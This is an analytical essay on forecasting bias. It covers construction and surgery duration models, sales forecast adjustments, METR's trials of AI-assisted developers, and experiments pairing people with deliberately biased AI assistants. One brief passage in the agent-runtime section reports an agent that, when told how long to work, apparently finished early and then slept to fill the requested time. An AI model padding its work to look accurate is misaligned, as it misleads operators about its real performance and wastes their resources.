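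The first practical use, in October 2004, was a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. The forecast was £320 million, including £64 million for contingencies. The engineering firm Ove Arup calculated that the project would need £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for an 80% chance. The line opened in 2014, three years late, at a cost of £628 million in 2004 prices. Raising the forecast to £357 million would have covered only £37 million of the £308 million overrun.

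One project is weak evidence about a method, and the reviewers had warned that their figures were probably too low. The uplifts in the guidance were meant for projects that had reached the decision to build, but the tram line was at an earlier stage, when risks are higher. So a correction based on the bias measured at one stage of planning can be wrong at another.

Choosing the reference class causes a similar difficulty. Someone forecasting how long it will take to write a psychology textbook could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks, and might get a different estimate from each. The narrowest class resembles the new project most closely but contains the fewest cases.

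### Public projects in New York

A statistical model can use many features of a project instead of relying on one class. *A Comparative Evaluation of CatBoost Decision Trees and Expert Intuition* (Lauble, Steuer and Haghsheno, 2023) compared such a model with planners on 367 public construction projects in New York City. The paper treated the duration in a project's first record as the expert's forecast and the duration in its last record as the outcome. Its model, CatBoost, builds a series of small decision trees, each reducing the errors left by the previous ones.

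The planners' first forecasts averaged 2,291 days, about 16% below the average final duration of 2,723 days. The mean absolute error was 528 days. If both averages cover the same projects, forecasts that were too short account for about 480 of those 528 days, and forecasts that were too long account for the other 48.

| Forecast | Used later changes | Used economic data | Mean absolute error (days) | Median error (days) | Projects where the planner was closer |
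|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | – | – | 528 | 365 | – |
| Model | no | no | 486 | 357 | 55% |
| Model | no | yes | 253 | 184 | 60% |
| Model | yes | no | 290 | 191 | 43% |
| Model | yes | yes | 212 | 157 | 41% |

All four versions of the model had a lower average error than the planners, but two of them had an unfair advantage because their inputs included the total changes to a project's budget and schedule, which nobody knows when the project starts. The other two may also have used some information from after the start, because Lauble and colleagues trained the model on each project's last record, and the inputs they list include the phase the project had reached.

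The planners were closer to the outcome than the two versions without the change data in 55% and 60% of projects, even though the planners' average error was larger. Their error was zero in a quarter of projects but reached 4,528 days in the worst case. Forecasting a six-year project to the day is remarkable, so some of those schedules may not have been revised yet. The city's data include expected completion dates as late as 2032, and it is unclear whether all 367 projects had finished. If some had not, the true shortfall is probably larger than 16%.

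The comparison uses the planners' raw forecasts, but the published averages and standard deviations allow a rough version of the recalibrated-member test from the previous section. The planners' root mean squared error is about 840 days, and adding 432 days to every forecast would cut it to about 720. The model with neither change data nor economic data has a root mean squared error of about 690 days, so a constant correction would have removed most of its advantage over the planners.

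The version with economic data has a much smaller error than both, at about 370 days. The data are national statistics, such as inflation and unemployment, for the year in which design began, so they are the same for every project whose design began that year. It is hard to see why they would roughly halve the error of a model whose listed inputs already included the start date. I would want to see this result replicated before relying on it.

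The planner was closer than this version of the model in 60% of projects, but came within a year of the outcome in at most half. So in at least about a tenth of projects, both missed by a year or more and the model missed by more. The study does not report whether the model's errors ran high or low, so it cannot show whether the two biases would have offset each other. But Lauble and colleagues found that the model tended to be the better choice in unstable economic conditions and for water supply projects, which might help in choosing which estimate to use for a given project.

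### Surgeons' estimates

Surgeons estimate the length of operations poorly, even though their jobs are much shorter than construction projects and they find out the same day whether they were right. The University of Washington describes a study of more than 45,000 operations by 92 surgeons over four years, in which the surgeons' estimates were accurate 30% of the time. Models fitted to individual surgeons raised this to 39%, and to more than 50% for the top third of surgeons. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Operating Room Management* gives a similar comparison, with the share of operations predicted to within 10% rising from 32% under the hospital's standard method to 39%. The study itself, *Improving Operating Room Efficiency* (2019), notes that earlier models had included data not available at the time of scheduling, as did two of the New York models.

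Most of the surgeons' estimates were too short, according to *AI Tries to Improve Surgeons' On-Time Performance*, a commentary by the physician Chuck Dinerstein. He suspects that the underestimates were strategic, since a surgeon who wants to fit five hours of surgery into a four-hour slot has a reason to understate the length of at least one operation. That is a guess, but it would explain why the estimates stayed too short despite so much practice and feedback.

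A randomised trial with 683 colorectal and gynaecological patients compared surgical schedules set with and without a model's forecasts of operating times. The forecasts cut patients' average wait from 49.4 minutes to 16.3, Physician's Weekly reports, and surgeons did not wait any longer between cases. The researchers said that the model had reduced the tendency to underestimate operating times. The trial did not test a fixed upward correction, so it cannot show how much of the improvement depended on what the model had learned about particular operations.

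The more recent *Development and Evaluation of an Operative Case Length Prediction Model* covers 55,495 operations and compares a learned model with the forecasts built into the hospital's electronic records, rather than with surgeons' estimates. On 8,728 later operations, the learned model had a mean absolute error of 39.6 minutes, compared with 51.8 for the built-in forecasts, but it was within 30 minutes of the actual time for only 213 more operations. It explained 78% of the variation in durations, compared with 50% for the built-in forecasts.

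### Why conservative models are too low on long jobs

A model that explains 78% of the variation still lacks the information behind the other 22%. If it minimises squared error, it will respond to what it cannot predict by keeping its forecasts closer to the average than the actual durations are. For a task that actually takes T days, its typical forecast is then

forecast = m + k(T − m)

where m is the average duration of past tasks and k is a shrinkage factor between 0 and 1. Suppose m is 100 days and k is 0.6. A 200-day task then gets a typical forecast of 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 160 days, and a 60-day task gets 100 − 0.6 × 40 = 76 days. The table sets this model beside a planner whose forecasts are always 20% too short.

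| Actual duration | Planner | Model | Average of the two | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 76 | 62 | +2 |
| 100 | 80 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
| 200 | 160 | 160 | 160 | −40 |
| 300 | 240 | 220 | 230 | −70 |

The two biases point in opposite directions only on tasks shorter than average. On the 200-day task, both forecasts are 40 days too low, so averaging them doesn't reduce the error. On the 300-day task, the model's forecast is lower than the planner's.

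The problem is easy to miss because durations are usually skewed. In the New York data, they ranged from 656 to 10,049 days, and more than half of the projects were shorter than average. A conservative model would tend to offset the planners' optimism on these shorter projects, but it would add to their underestimates of the very long ones, where an error is likely to be most expensive.

Whether recalibration can remove the shrinkage depends on its cause. The model in the first section made forecasts that were too close to the average, and spreading them out fixed the problem. But a perfectly calibrated model also produces the pattern in the table. When it forecasts 160 days, such tasks take 160 days on average. But some tasks that turn out to take 200 days looked shorter beforehand, which lowers the average forecast for 200-day tasks. For a calibrated model, k equals the share of the variation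 it explains. If the surgery model is calibrated, an operation that takes an hour longer than average will typically get a forecast only 47 minutes longer than average.

Stretching a calibrated model's forecasts would make them less accurate, because the model lacks information. A planner who knows why a particular task will be long may be able to supply that information, even if the planner's own forecast is too low. The planner would then help by adding information, since the planner and the model have no opposite biases to cancel on such tasks.

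### Agents that forecast their own runtime

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected time estimates from three AI agents, which are language models that work through a task using software tools: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's Fable 5.1. The researchers asked each agent how many minutes it would need for each of 222 tasks, then timed the agents on separate runs with no time limit. The tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and ranged from science questions to programming and automated research.

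| Agent | Forecasts that were too high | Median forecast | Median runtime | Average ratio of forecast to runtime | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 15 minutes | 6 minutes | about 3 | factor of 3.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 15 minutes | 10 minutes | 1.4 | factor of 2.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 63% | 15 minutes | 13 minutes | 1.3 | factor of 2.6 |

(The averages are geometric means, which suit ratios. A typical miss by a factor of 2 means forecasting half or double the actual time.)

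On average, all three agents overestimated how long tasks would take, which is the reverse of the planning fallacy. Recalibration looks promising for Sol. Its forecasts were about three times too long for short and long tasks alike, so dividing them by three would correct most of the error. The other two agents' forecasts were only 1.3 or 1.4 times too long on average, but they were typically off by a factor of more than 2.5. Most of their error therefore varied from task to task, and no constant correction could remove it.

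None of the three showed much shrinkage. When a task took 10% longer, forecasts from Fable and Sol were about 9% longer, and Astra's were about 11% longer. By contrast, in a preliminary study of programming tasks, two earlier models, GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.8, tended to forecast around an hour and a half whatever the task. On average, Opus forecast 99 minutes and took 85, while GPT-5.5 forecast 72 and took 17.5. Opus looked well calibrated only because its runs happened to last about as long as its usual forecast.

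These high forecasts should not be averaged with people's low ones, because they are forecasts of different things. An agent's 15 minutes refers to its own runtime, which depends partly on the speed of the company's servers, whereas a person's two days refers to human work. In another preliminary study, Fable 5 forecast about four times longer for a skilled professional than for itself, and Sol about three times longer. For one large programming project, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes for itself and 240,000 for a human. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko do not compare the forecasts for humans with how long people actually took, so their results do not show whether agents overestimate human work.

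When an agent and a person each do part of a job, it makes sense to add their forecasts. Suppose an agent forecasts 15 minutes for its part and takes 10, and a person forecasts 120 minutes for checking the result and takes 150. The total forecast is 135 minutes and the job takes 160. The agent's overestimate offsets only 5 minutes of the person's 30-minute underestimate.

A forecast can also influence how long a task takes. When the researchers told the agents how long to work, Astra finished within 5% of the requested time in 63% of runs, although it was poor at forecasting how long it would take without such an instruction. An operator could therefore make Astra's forecasts look accurate by telling it to work for as long as it had forecast. This would not show foresight, and some of the time might be wasted. In 14 of the 158 runs that the researchers reviewed, Astra appeared to finish and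 then slept.

People's forecasts and behaviour affect each other. In experiments on the planning fallacy, people who made concrete plans for when and where they would work became even more optimistic at first. But they started sooner and had fewer interruptions, and their later predictions were less biased.

### Forecasts of work done with AI

People increasingly need to forecast how long jobs will take when done with an AI's help. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run in early 2025 by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. In the trial, 16 experienced software developers forecast how long each of 246 tasks would take with and without AI tools. A simulated coin toss then decided, for each task, whether they could use the tools.

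The developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer with it. Afterwards, they still estimated that it had saved them 20%. Outside experts in economics and machine learning were even further off, forecasting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

The developers still had a fair idea of which tasks would take longer. Their forecasts correlated with actual times at 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without it. If their forecasts for unaided work were right on average, their forecasts for work with AI were about 36% too short. Multiplying those by 1.57 would have removed the bias while keeping the information about which tasks were long.

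*Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar error among the general public. One group of 401 people forecast how long 24 short tasks would take, such as naming ten Olympic medallists or summarising an article. Another 836 people did the tasks, either alone or with the language model GPT-4o. On average, the forecasts for working alone were accurate to within three seconds, but the tasks done with AI took 58 seconds longer than forecast. The forecasters expected AI to save 68 seconds. It saved 26 seconds on the harder tasks but made no difference overall.

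The accurate forecasts for unaided work do not necessarily contradict the planning fallacy, because the forecasters were not going to do the tasks themselves and a task of a few minutes leaves little room for unexpected delays. The average was also accurate partly because errors on different kinds of task offset each other. Forecasters underestimated the time for processing and summarising information by 29 seconds and overestimated the time for writing and editing by 24 seconds. Because nobody both forecast and did the tasks, the study measures bias but not error correlation.

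People expected AI to save more time than it did. On one logic problem, they expected it to save more than two minutes, but they took nearly two minutes longer with it. GPT-4o took only about three seconds to respond, and people spent the rest of the time writing prompts and reading answers, so a faster model would hardly help with tasks like these unless people also spent less time on those steps. Working with AI did feel easier, with effort ratings 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale, and Yu and colleagues suggest that people may mistake saved effort for saved time.

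The size of the error in software development has probably changed already. METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the original trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) report in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that its results are unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed also held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI, so the trial probably missed the tasks where AI helps most.

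With that caveat, METR (2026) estimates that AI cut the returning developers' time by 18%, with a confidence interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. It estimates a 4% reduction for the new recruits. If the 18% is roughly right, the returning developers' original forecast of a 24% saving would by then have been nearly correct, and multiplying their time forecasts by 1.57 would have made them far too long.

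There are also signs that developers know where AI will help. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the second trial and estimated a speedup of 6% overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. Developers' general impressions of how much AI helps are harder to trust. In a survey published in May (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Of all the groups surveyed, METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in the value of their work, possibly because they knew about the earlier gap between perceived and actual speed.

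The time that AI saves also depends on which model people use. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants spent eight hours making a program for training language models run faster. Those using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what those using an earlier model, Opus 4.6, achieved in eight. A planner whose forecasts had been right on average with Opus 4.6 would have overestimated the time for this task by about 80% after switching to Fable 5.

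## Field studies of people and models forecasting together

Companies have combined people's forecasts with statistical ones for decades, mostly to predict sales. Some of their records are detailed enough to run a version of the recalibrated-member test.

The best-known study is *Database Models and Managerial Intuition: 50% Model + 50% Manager* (Blattberg and Hoch, 1990). It covers five business forecasting situations, each with forecasts from managers and from a simple statistical model. In all five, combining the two beat using either alone. On average, the combination raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that a forecast explains, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better single forecast. These figures imply that R² rose from about 0.56 to about 0.65.

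Offsetting biases probably don't explain this gain. Researchers usually calculate R² by fitting a regression, which shifts and rescales the forecasts to fit the outcomes, so always forecasting 20% too high would not lower a manager's R². If Blattberg and Hoch did this, they in effect recalibrated each forecast before comparing it with the combination, and the gain must have come from information in the weaker forecast that the stronger one lacked.

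Their own explanation is that managers have useful intuition. They isolate it by removing from a manager's forecast everything that the model's variables could have predicted. If the remainder still helps to predict sales, the manager must be drawing on something outside the database, perhaps a sense that a colour is going out of fashion.

The equal weights are a rule of thumb for firms that lack the records to fit better weights. The managers in Blattberg and Hoch's study made their forecasts independently of the model, but in most firms the manager sees the model's forecast first and then changes it.

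### Raising and lowering sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts from three manufacturers and a retailer. At each company, software extrapolated a product's past sales to produce a "system forecast". Staff from marketing, sales, production and other departments then met and adjusted the forecast if they expected something unusual, such as a promotion. At three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it.

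An earlier version, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2006), gives the fuller figures in this table. The "typical miss" is the median size of the error as a percentage of actual sales, whether the forecast was too high or too low.

| Forecasts | Median error before adjustment | Median error after | Typical miss before | Typical miss after | Moved in the wrong direction |
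|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 10% too low | 9% too high | 20% | 18% | 34% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 14% too high | 2% too low | 21% | 16% | 28% |
| Retailer, raised | 0% | 39% too high | 21% | 43% | 51% |
| Retailer, lowered | 22% too high | 4% too low | 25% | 21% | 21% |

The manufacturers' planners were good at choosing which forecasts to change, typically raising those that were too low and lowering those that were too high. But they overreacted to good news, turning a 10% shortfall into a 9% excess, and two thirds of the forecasts they raised ended up above actual sales. When they lowered forecasts in response to bad news, they did so by about the right amount. Fildes and colleagues conclude that planners were also too optimistic when lowering forecasts, but the evidence is thin, since slightly under half of the manufacturers' lowered forecasts ended up above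 actual sales.

The retailer's planners did far worse when they raised forecasts in response to good news. The forecasts they raised had already been about right, and in half of these cases sales were below the original forecast. Fildes and colleagues found that the retailer often confused its forecast with its decision about how much to stock, which probably explains much of the bias. A shop that would rather have unsold goods than empty shelves has a reason to enter a high forecast. Averaging that forecast with a model's would reduce the shop's safety margin without anyone having decided to do so.

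### Halving the adjustment

When a planner has already seen and changed the system forecast, averaging the original and changed forecasts is the same as halving the planner's adjustment. Fildes and colleagues fitted the weights of another combination rule to earlier data, then tested both that rule and the simple average on later data. The table shows the typical error of each forecast.

| Forecasts | System forecast | Full adjustment | Half the adjustment | Fitted rule |
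|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, raised | 21.0% | 21.7% | 18.1% | 18.9% |
| Manufacturers, lowered | 19.2% | 18.3% | 16.9% | 18.4% |
| Retailer, raised | 26.1% | 41.8% | 31.1% | 21.1% |
| Retailer, lowered | 28.0% | 19.4% | 23.2% | 11.8% |

Halving the increases that manufacturers made to their system forecasts worked because the two biases offset each other. The system forecasts were typically about 10% too low and the raised forecasts about 9% too high, so the midpoint had little bias. The retailer's system forecasts had no such shortfall, so halving its planners' increases left much of the bias in place, and ignoring the increases would have been better.

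When planners had lowered a forecast, halving their cut mostly did harm, because the cuts were already about the right size. The manufacturers' typical error fell, but only because of one of the three companies, and their mean error rose from 29.8% to 49.3%. The mean rose because some system forecasts had been far too high, and halving the cuts undid much of the planners' correction.

The fitted weights show the same asymmetry. For the manufacturers, the best rule kept 45% of an increase and 99% of a cut; for the retailer, it kept 27% and 62%. Fildes and colleagues acknowledge that planners might respond to such a rule by exaggerating their adjustments to get the forecast they want.

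These weights also allow a rough recalibrated-member test, because the t-statistic of a weight (its size relative to its uncertainty) implies how much error the adjustment removes compared with the best rescaling of the system forecast alone. Including the manufacturers' adjustments cut the squared error by at least a sixth where planners had raised the forecast, and by at least two fifths where they had lowered it. For the retailer, the reductions were about an eighth and a fifth. The planners therefore added information, even those whose raw adjustments made forecasts worse. These estimates come from the data used to fit the weights and exclude the most extreme cases, so they probably overstate the planners' contribution somewhat. But the analysis fits raised and lowered forecasts separately, so the rescaled system forecast already reflects the direction of the planners' adjustments, which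 makes their contribution look smaller.

A better model might have worked out most of what the planners knew. The retailer's system forecasts were poor. For the products whose forecasts planners lowered, repeating the previous week's sales gave a typical error of 15%, compared with 25% for the system forecast and 21% after adjustment. This comparison is slightly unfair to the planners, who had only provisional figures for the latest week. When Fildes and colleagues added the latest sales and the latest forecast error to their rule, the weight on the retailer's cuts fell from 62% to 37%, and the weight on its increases fell from 27% to 20%. The manufacturers' weights fell less, to 80% for cuts and 42% for increases. Some, but not all, of the retail planners' apparent insight therefore came from correcting a bad model.

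### How the error measure changes the verdict

Percentage errors exaggerate the harm done by raising forecasts. Suppose the system forecast is 100 units and a planner raises it to 150. If sales are 200, the change reduces the error by 50 units, or 25% of sales. If sales are 50, it increases the error by the same 50 units, which is 100% of sales. A planner who is right half the time would look harmful on average, despite doing as much good as harm in units.

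Davydenko, Fildes and Trapero (2010), in *Judgmental Adjustments to Demand Forecasts*, found this distortion in the records of a consumer goods company. When its planners raised forecasts, the mean percentage error barely changed, going from 26.0% to 26.1%. But when the researchers compared the size of the errors in units, product by product, they found that raising forecasts had reduced the error by about 12% and lowering them had reduced it by about 20%. Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, argue that many common error measures are unsuitable for judging adjustments. The 2006 study may therefore have made the manufacturers' increases look worse than they were, though only a very large distortion could explain why the retailer's typical error doubled.

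Davydenko and colleagues also tried to correct the forecasts of a second company, using 7,544 monthly records for 413 products. They used about 80% of the data to learn how the error of the final forecast depended on the size of the planners' adjustment, and tested the correction on the rest. The planners' adjustments had reduced the error by about 7% compared with the system forecast, and correcting the adjusted forecasts increased the reduction to about 16%.

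This second step is a better way of weighting the system forecast and the planner's change to it, not a recalibration, because it depends on knowing both. A linear version would have come very close to Blattberg and Hoch's equal weights. There is no comparison with a system forecast corrected from its own past errors. If that correction alone had reduced the error by 10%, for example, only the remaining six percentage points of the reduction would have required a planner.

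*Light-touch forecasting* (2025) has since found the same asymmetry in two case studies with more than 3.5 million forecasting decisions. Planners were accurate about the direction of an adjustment and the size of cuts, but inaccurate about the size of increases. The paper proposes a method that uses planners only for what they do well. The method was about as accurate as more traditional ones, but in an online experiment people spent 38% less time on planning with it than with traditional adjustment.

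### Asking only for what the model cannot see

A firm can also change what it asks its experts, who usually give a full forecast. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) proposes asking them instead for a "private information adjustment", meaning how much the algorithm's forecast should change to account for facts that the expert knows and the algorithm does not use.

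Surgery is a natural application. Suppose an algorithm forecasts 120 minutes for an operation, based on the procedure and the patient's recorded history. The surgeon knows from examining the patient that scar tissue will add 30 minutes, but habitually underestimates by 25 minutes, and so forecasts 125. The operation takes 150 minutes. Averaging the two forecasts gives 122.5 minutes, because the average includes half of the surgeon's bias and only half of the time added by the scar tissue. Asking the surgeon only how much time the scar tissue will add, then adding that to the algorithm's forecast, gives 150 minutes.

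Recalibration would also have worked, since adding 25 minutes to the surgeon's 125 gives 150. The theoretical case for the new question therefore needs a different reason, and in Ibrahim and colleagues' proof the reason is that the question reduces noise. To give a full forecast, the surgeon has to weigh the recorded facts as well as the private ones, and will weigh them a little differently each time. The algorithm already handles the recorded facts consistently, so the surgeon's weighing of them adds only noise, which the adjustment question avoids by not asking for it.

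A simplified example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the algorithm accounts perfectly for the recorded facts, while the private facts shift the length of operations with a standard deviation of 20 minutes. On its own, the algorithm has a mean squared error of 400. The analyst then adds the surgeon's answer as an input and uses past operations to find the best weight for it. The figures below are invented and assume that the surgeon's errors on the two kinds of facts are unrelated.

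| Surgeon's noise on recorded facts | Surgeon's noise on private facts | Error using the full forecast | Error using the adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 222 | 80 |
| 0 minutes | 10 minutes | 80 | 80 |
| 20 minutes | 20 minutes | 267 | 200 |

In the second row, the surgeon is perfectly consistent about the recorded facts, so the algorithm can subtract its own forecast from the surgeon's to recover the same adjustment, and the two questions are equally good. In the third row, the surgeon is so erratic about the private facts that the choice of question matters less than in the first row. Ibrahim and colleagues prove both patterns in their models. Their experiments with students and online workers supported the predictions, although the participants knew exactly which facts the algorithm had, and a surgeon may not.

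That matters because an expert who doesn't know what the algorithm uses may count a fact twice, for example by adding time for the patient's weight when the algorithm has already included it. Forecasters who see the algorithm's number can also engage in what Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025), in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, call naïve advice weighting, which means blending their own forecast with the algorithm's in much the same proportions whether or not they have information it lacks. A surgeon who always averages the two forecasts would add only part of the time needed for the scar tissue, and would change the forecast for routine operations without good reason.

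Hospital records suggest that asking surgeons a narrower question could help. Kwong, Noorchenarboo and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Predict How Long a Surgery Will Take*, compared surgeons with six machine-learning models on 17,246 operations at three hospitals. The surgeons' estimates averaged more than 18 minutes too short, while the best model's bias was less than half a minute. A plain average of the two would therefore be about 9 minutes too short, almost entirely because of the surgeons' bias. *Can statisticians beat surgeons at the planning of operations?* (2013) found that statistical methods often did better than surgeons at an Amsterdam hospital, but cautions that this does not make the surgeons' predictions worthless.

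### Ship refits and the total of many small errors

Li and Lafond (2023), in *Hybrid Human-AI Forecasting for Task Duration Estimation in Ship Refit*, combine human and AI forecasts of how long the tasks in a ship refit will take. A refit takes a ship out of service to restore or modernise it. Boudreault, Simard and colleagues (2022), in *A Constraint Programming Approach to Ship Refit Project Scheduling*, explain that a refit can involve hundreds or thousands of tasks and last more than a year. The shipyard has to plan the time window years in advance, and the ship must leave the dock if the work overruns.

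Bias matters more in a job like this than in a single task. Suppose a planner's forecasts for 500 tasks are one hour too short on average, and the remaining errors are unrelated to one another, with a standard deviation of 10 hours. The bias is barely noticeable on any one task, but it adds up to 500 hours of work over the whole refit. The remaining errors mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 224 hours.

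Averaging the planner's forecasts with those of a model that were one hour too long would remove the planner's bias, but so would adding an hour to each of the planner's forecasts. The shipyard would need to compare the two options on individual tasks and on the total, because a combination that reduces noise helps most with scheduling individual tasks, while a small remaining bias matters most for the completion date.

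### Stock analysts and economic forecasters

Stock analysts' forecasts also tend to be too optimistic. Abolghasemi, Ganbold and Rotaru (2023), in *Human vs Large Language Models*, cite a study by Li and colleagues from the same year, which found that ChatGPT could correct this bias when forecasting the performance of listed companies. The correction may only be recalibration, which doesn't require a language model. ChatGPT would add information only if it could identify which forecasts were more inflated than usual.

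Abolghasemi and colleagues' experiment compared 123 people with five language models of that period on retail sales forecasts. The better models, ChatGPT-4 and Bing, were about as accurate as the people, and both people and models made larger errors during promotions. This shared weakness makes combining them look less promising, because a second opinion is most valuable when the first forecaster is struggling. However, the study measured only the size of errors, not their direction, so averaging could still have helped if people overestimated the effect of promotions and the models underestimated it.

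Economists have adjusted their models by hand for much longer. The Boston Fed's *Man vs. Model?* (1990) compared three unadjusted models with four prominent forecasters who adjusted theirs. The adjusted forecasts tended to be more accurate, with important exceptions. Since the forecasters and the unadjusted models differed in other ways too, the article also compared adjusted and unadjusted forecasts from the same models. Adjustment again improved accuracy more often than not. The second comparison is more convincing, but it doesn't show whether the adjustments helped by adding fresh news or only by correcting a model's recurring errors.

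### Who chooses which forecasts to adjust

Most of these records come from firms whose staff decided when to intervene. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) reports that four companies, three manufacturers and a retailer, adjusted their forecasts too much. The manufacturers adjusted between 61% and 92% of their forecasts, and the retailer adjusted 8% in one product group and 14% in the other. Small adjustments were often in the wrong direction. Only 36% of the retailer's smaller increases were in the right direction, compared with 61% of its larger ones.

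Because planners chose which forecasts to adjust, comparing adjusted forecasts with unadjusted ones is misleading. The manufacturers' planners picked the harder cases. The typical miss on those products fell from 20% or 21% to between 16% and 18% after adjustment, but it was still larger than the typical miss of about 14% on the forecasts they left alone. Fildes and colleagues deal with this problem by comparing each adjusted forecast with its own earlier version. That comparison doesn't show how planners would do on the forecasts they left alone, so a firm that took the results as a reason to require adjustments everywhere could be disappointed.

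Revilla, Saenz and colleagues (2023), in *Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, avoided the problem by randomising. They worked with a consumer goods company that supplied 1,888 products to a large Chinese online retailer. For 50 weeks, an AI system forecast demand for every product in six steps. The researchers randomly assigned 873 products to the AI alone, 746 to a process in which experienced forecasters could intervene at two of the steps, and 269 to one in which forecasters took part in all six. The last group was smaller because of the extra work involved.

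| Who took part | New products, 2 weeks ahead | New products, 13 weeks ahead | Established products, 2 weeks ahead | Established products, 13 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 81% | 105% | 50% | 159% |
| People at two steps | 100% | 92% | 31% | 135% |
| People at all six steps | 199% | 223% | 55% | 78% |

The table shows the average errors that Revilla and colleagues estimated for the fiftieth week. A product counted as new for its first six months on sale. For new products, full human involvement more than doubled the AI's error in both the two-week and 13-week forecasts, perhaps because people read patterns into a short and noisy sales history. For established products, the 13-week forecasts became more accurate as human involvement increased. In the two-week forecasts, a little involvement reduced the error, but full involvement did not.

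These are among the few results that separate the effect of involving people from the effect of letting them choose when to get involved. But they come from a single week that ended in April 2020, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when past sales must have been an unusually poor guide to future sales. People who had heard the news may have had an advantage over the AI that they would not normally have.

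Revilla and colleagues did not include a recalibrated version of the AI's forecasts, and few field studies do. Including one could change the conclusion for the established products. The paper treats the 13-week figures as errors, but its description of the measure suggests they may be ratios of forecast to actual demand. If so, the AI's forecasts were 59% too high on average, and the forecasters' adjustments left them 22% too low. Dividing all of the AI's forecasts by 1.59 would have removed the average excess without the forecasters. The company could settle the question by checking its records for the signed error of each product's forecast, to see whether the forecasters cut the ones that were too high or cut them all.

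## Experiments that give people an AI with a known bias

Unlike the firms in the field studies, researchers running an experiment can choose the AI's bias. They can then test whether opposite biases still cancel when a person combines the human and AI judgments in their head.

Shirasuna, Honda and Kagawa (2025) tested this directly in *Effective but untrustworthy*, beginning with a simulation in which a person estimates what percentage of an image is dark. The true figure is 50%, but the person's estimates centre on 60%. After seeing an AI's estimate, the person averages the two, giving more weight to whichever varies less. If they vary equally, an AI centred on 50% moves the person's average estimate to 55%, while an AI centred on 40% moves it to 50%.

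This advantage depends on how much weight people give their own estimates. If that weight is w, the final estimate is unbiased only if the AI's bias is w/(1 − w) times as large as the person's and in the opposite direction. Shirasuna and colleagues simulated people with three degrees of certainty, and their formula gives the figures below.

| Person | Weight on own estimate | Result with accurate AI | Result with AI centred on 40% | AI estimate needed to reach 50% |
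|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very sure | 86% | 58.6% | 57.2% | −12.5% |
| As certain as the AI | 50% | 55% | 50% | 40% |
| Unsure | 20% | 52% | 44% | 47.5% |

The AI centred on 40% works better for the middle person but much worse for the unsure person, who follows it so closely that their estimate overshoots the true percentage. No AI could fully correct the very sure person, because it would have to report that a negative percentage of the image was dark.

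### Five assistants with different biases

Shirasuna and colleagues recruited 512 people through a Japanese crowdsourcing service. Participants judged whether a patient had a disease by looking at images made of dark and light tiles, which stood for the patient's cells. The images ranged from 30% to 70% dark, and the right answer was "positive" if more than half of the image was dark. Each person judged 82 images alone, then again with an AI's verdict beside each one, and then once more alone. The AI labeled an image positive if its dark share exceeded a cut-off, which the researchers set at a different level for each of five groups.

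The researchers used each person's answers to estimate their threshold, the darkness at which they switched from mostly answering "negative" to mostly answering "positive". An unbiased person would switch at 50%. Most people switched slightly below 50%, so they found disease too readily. An AI with a cut-off below 50% had the same bias as these people, and one with a cut-off above 50% had the opposite bias.

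| AI's cut-off | AI's bias compared with most people's | People's switching point with the AI | People's accuracy on hard images | AI's own accuracy on hard images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | same direction, strong | 44.3% | 51.3% | 30% |
| 45% | same direction, moderate | 46.2% | 61.5% | 60% |
| 50% | none | 48.0% | 75.7% | 100% |
| 55% | opposite, moderate | 49.4% | 73.8% | 70% |
| 60% | opposite, strong | 49.2% | 70.2% | 70% |

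(Hard images were 43% to 53% dark. The last column follows from the cut-offs and leaves out images that were exactly half dark.)

The two opposed AIs brought people's switching points closest to 50%, as the simulation predicted, but they did not make people more accurate than the unbiased AI did. The difference in accuracy between the unbiased AI and the moderately opposed one (75.7% versus 73.8%) is too small to distinguish them, since Shirasuna and colleagues report confidence intervals of almost four points either way for such averages. The harm from a shared bias is much clearer, with accuracy falling from about 65% to 51% with the strongly biased AI and from about 70% to 62% with the moderately biased one.

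The choice of hard images complicates the comparison. Both opposed AIs called every hard image negative, which was correct for the 70% that were less than half dark. Some of their advantage over the AIs that shared people's bias therefore came from being right more often on these images. The switching points don't have this problem, because the researchers estimated them from all 82 images.

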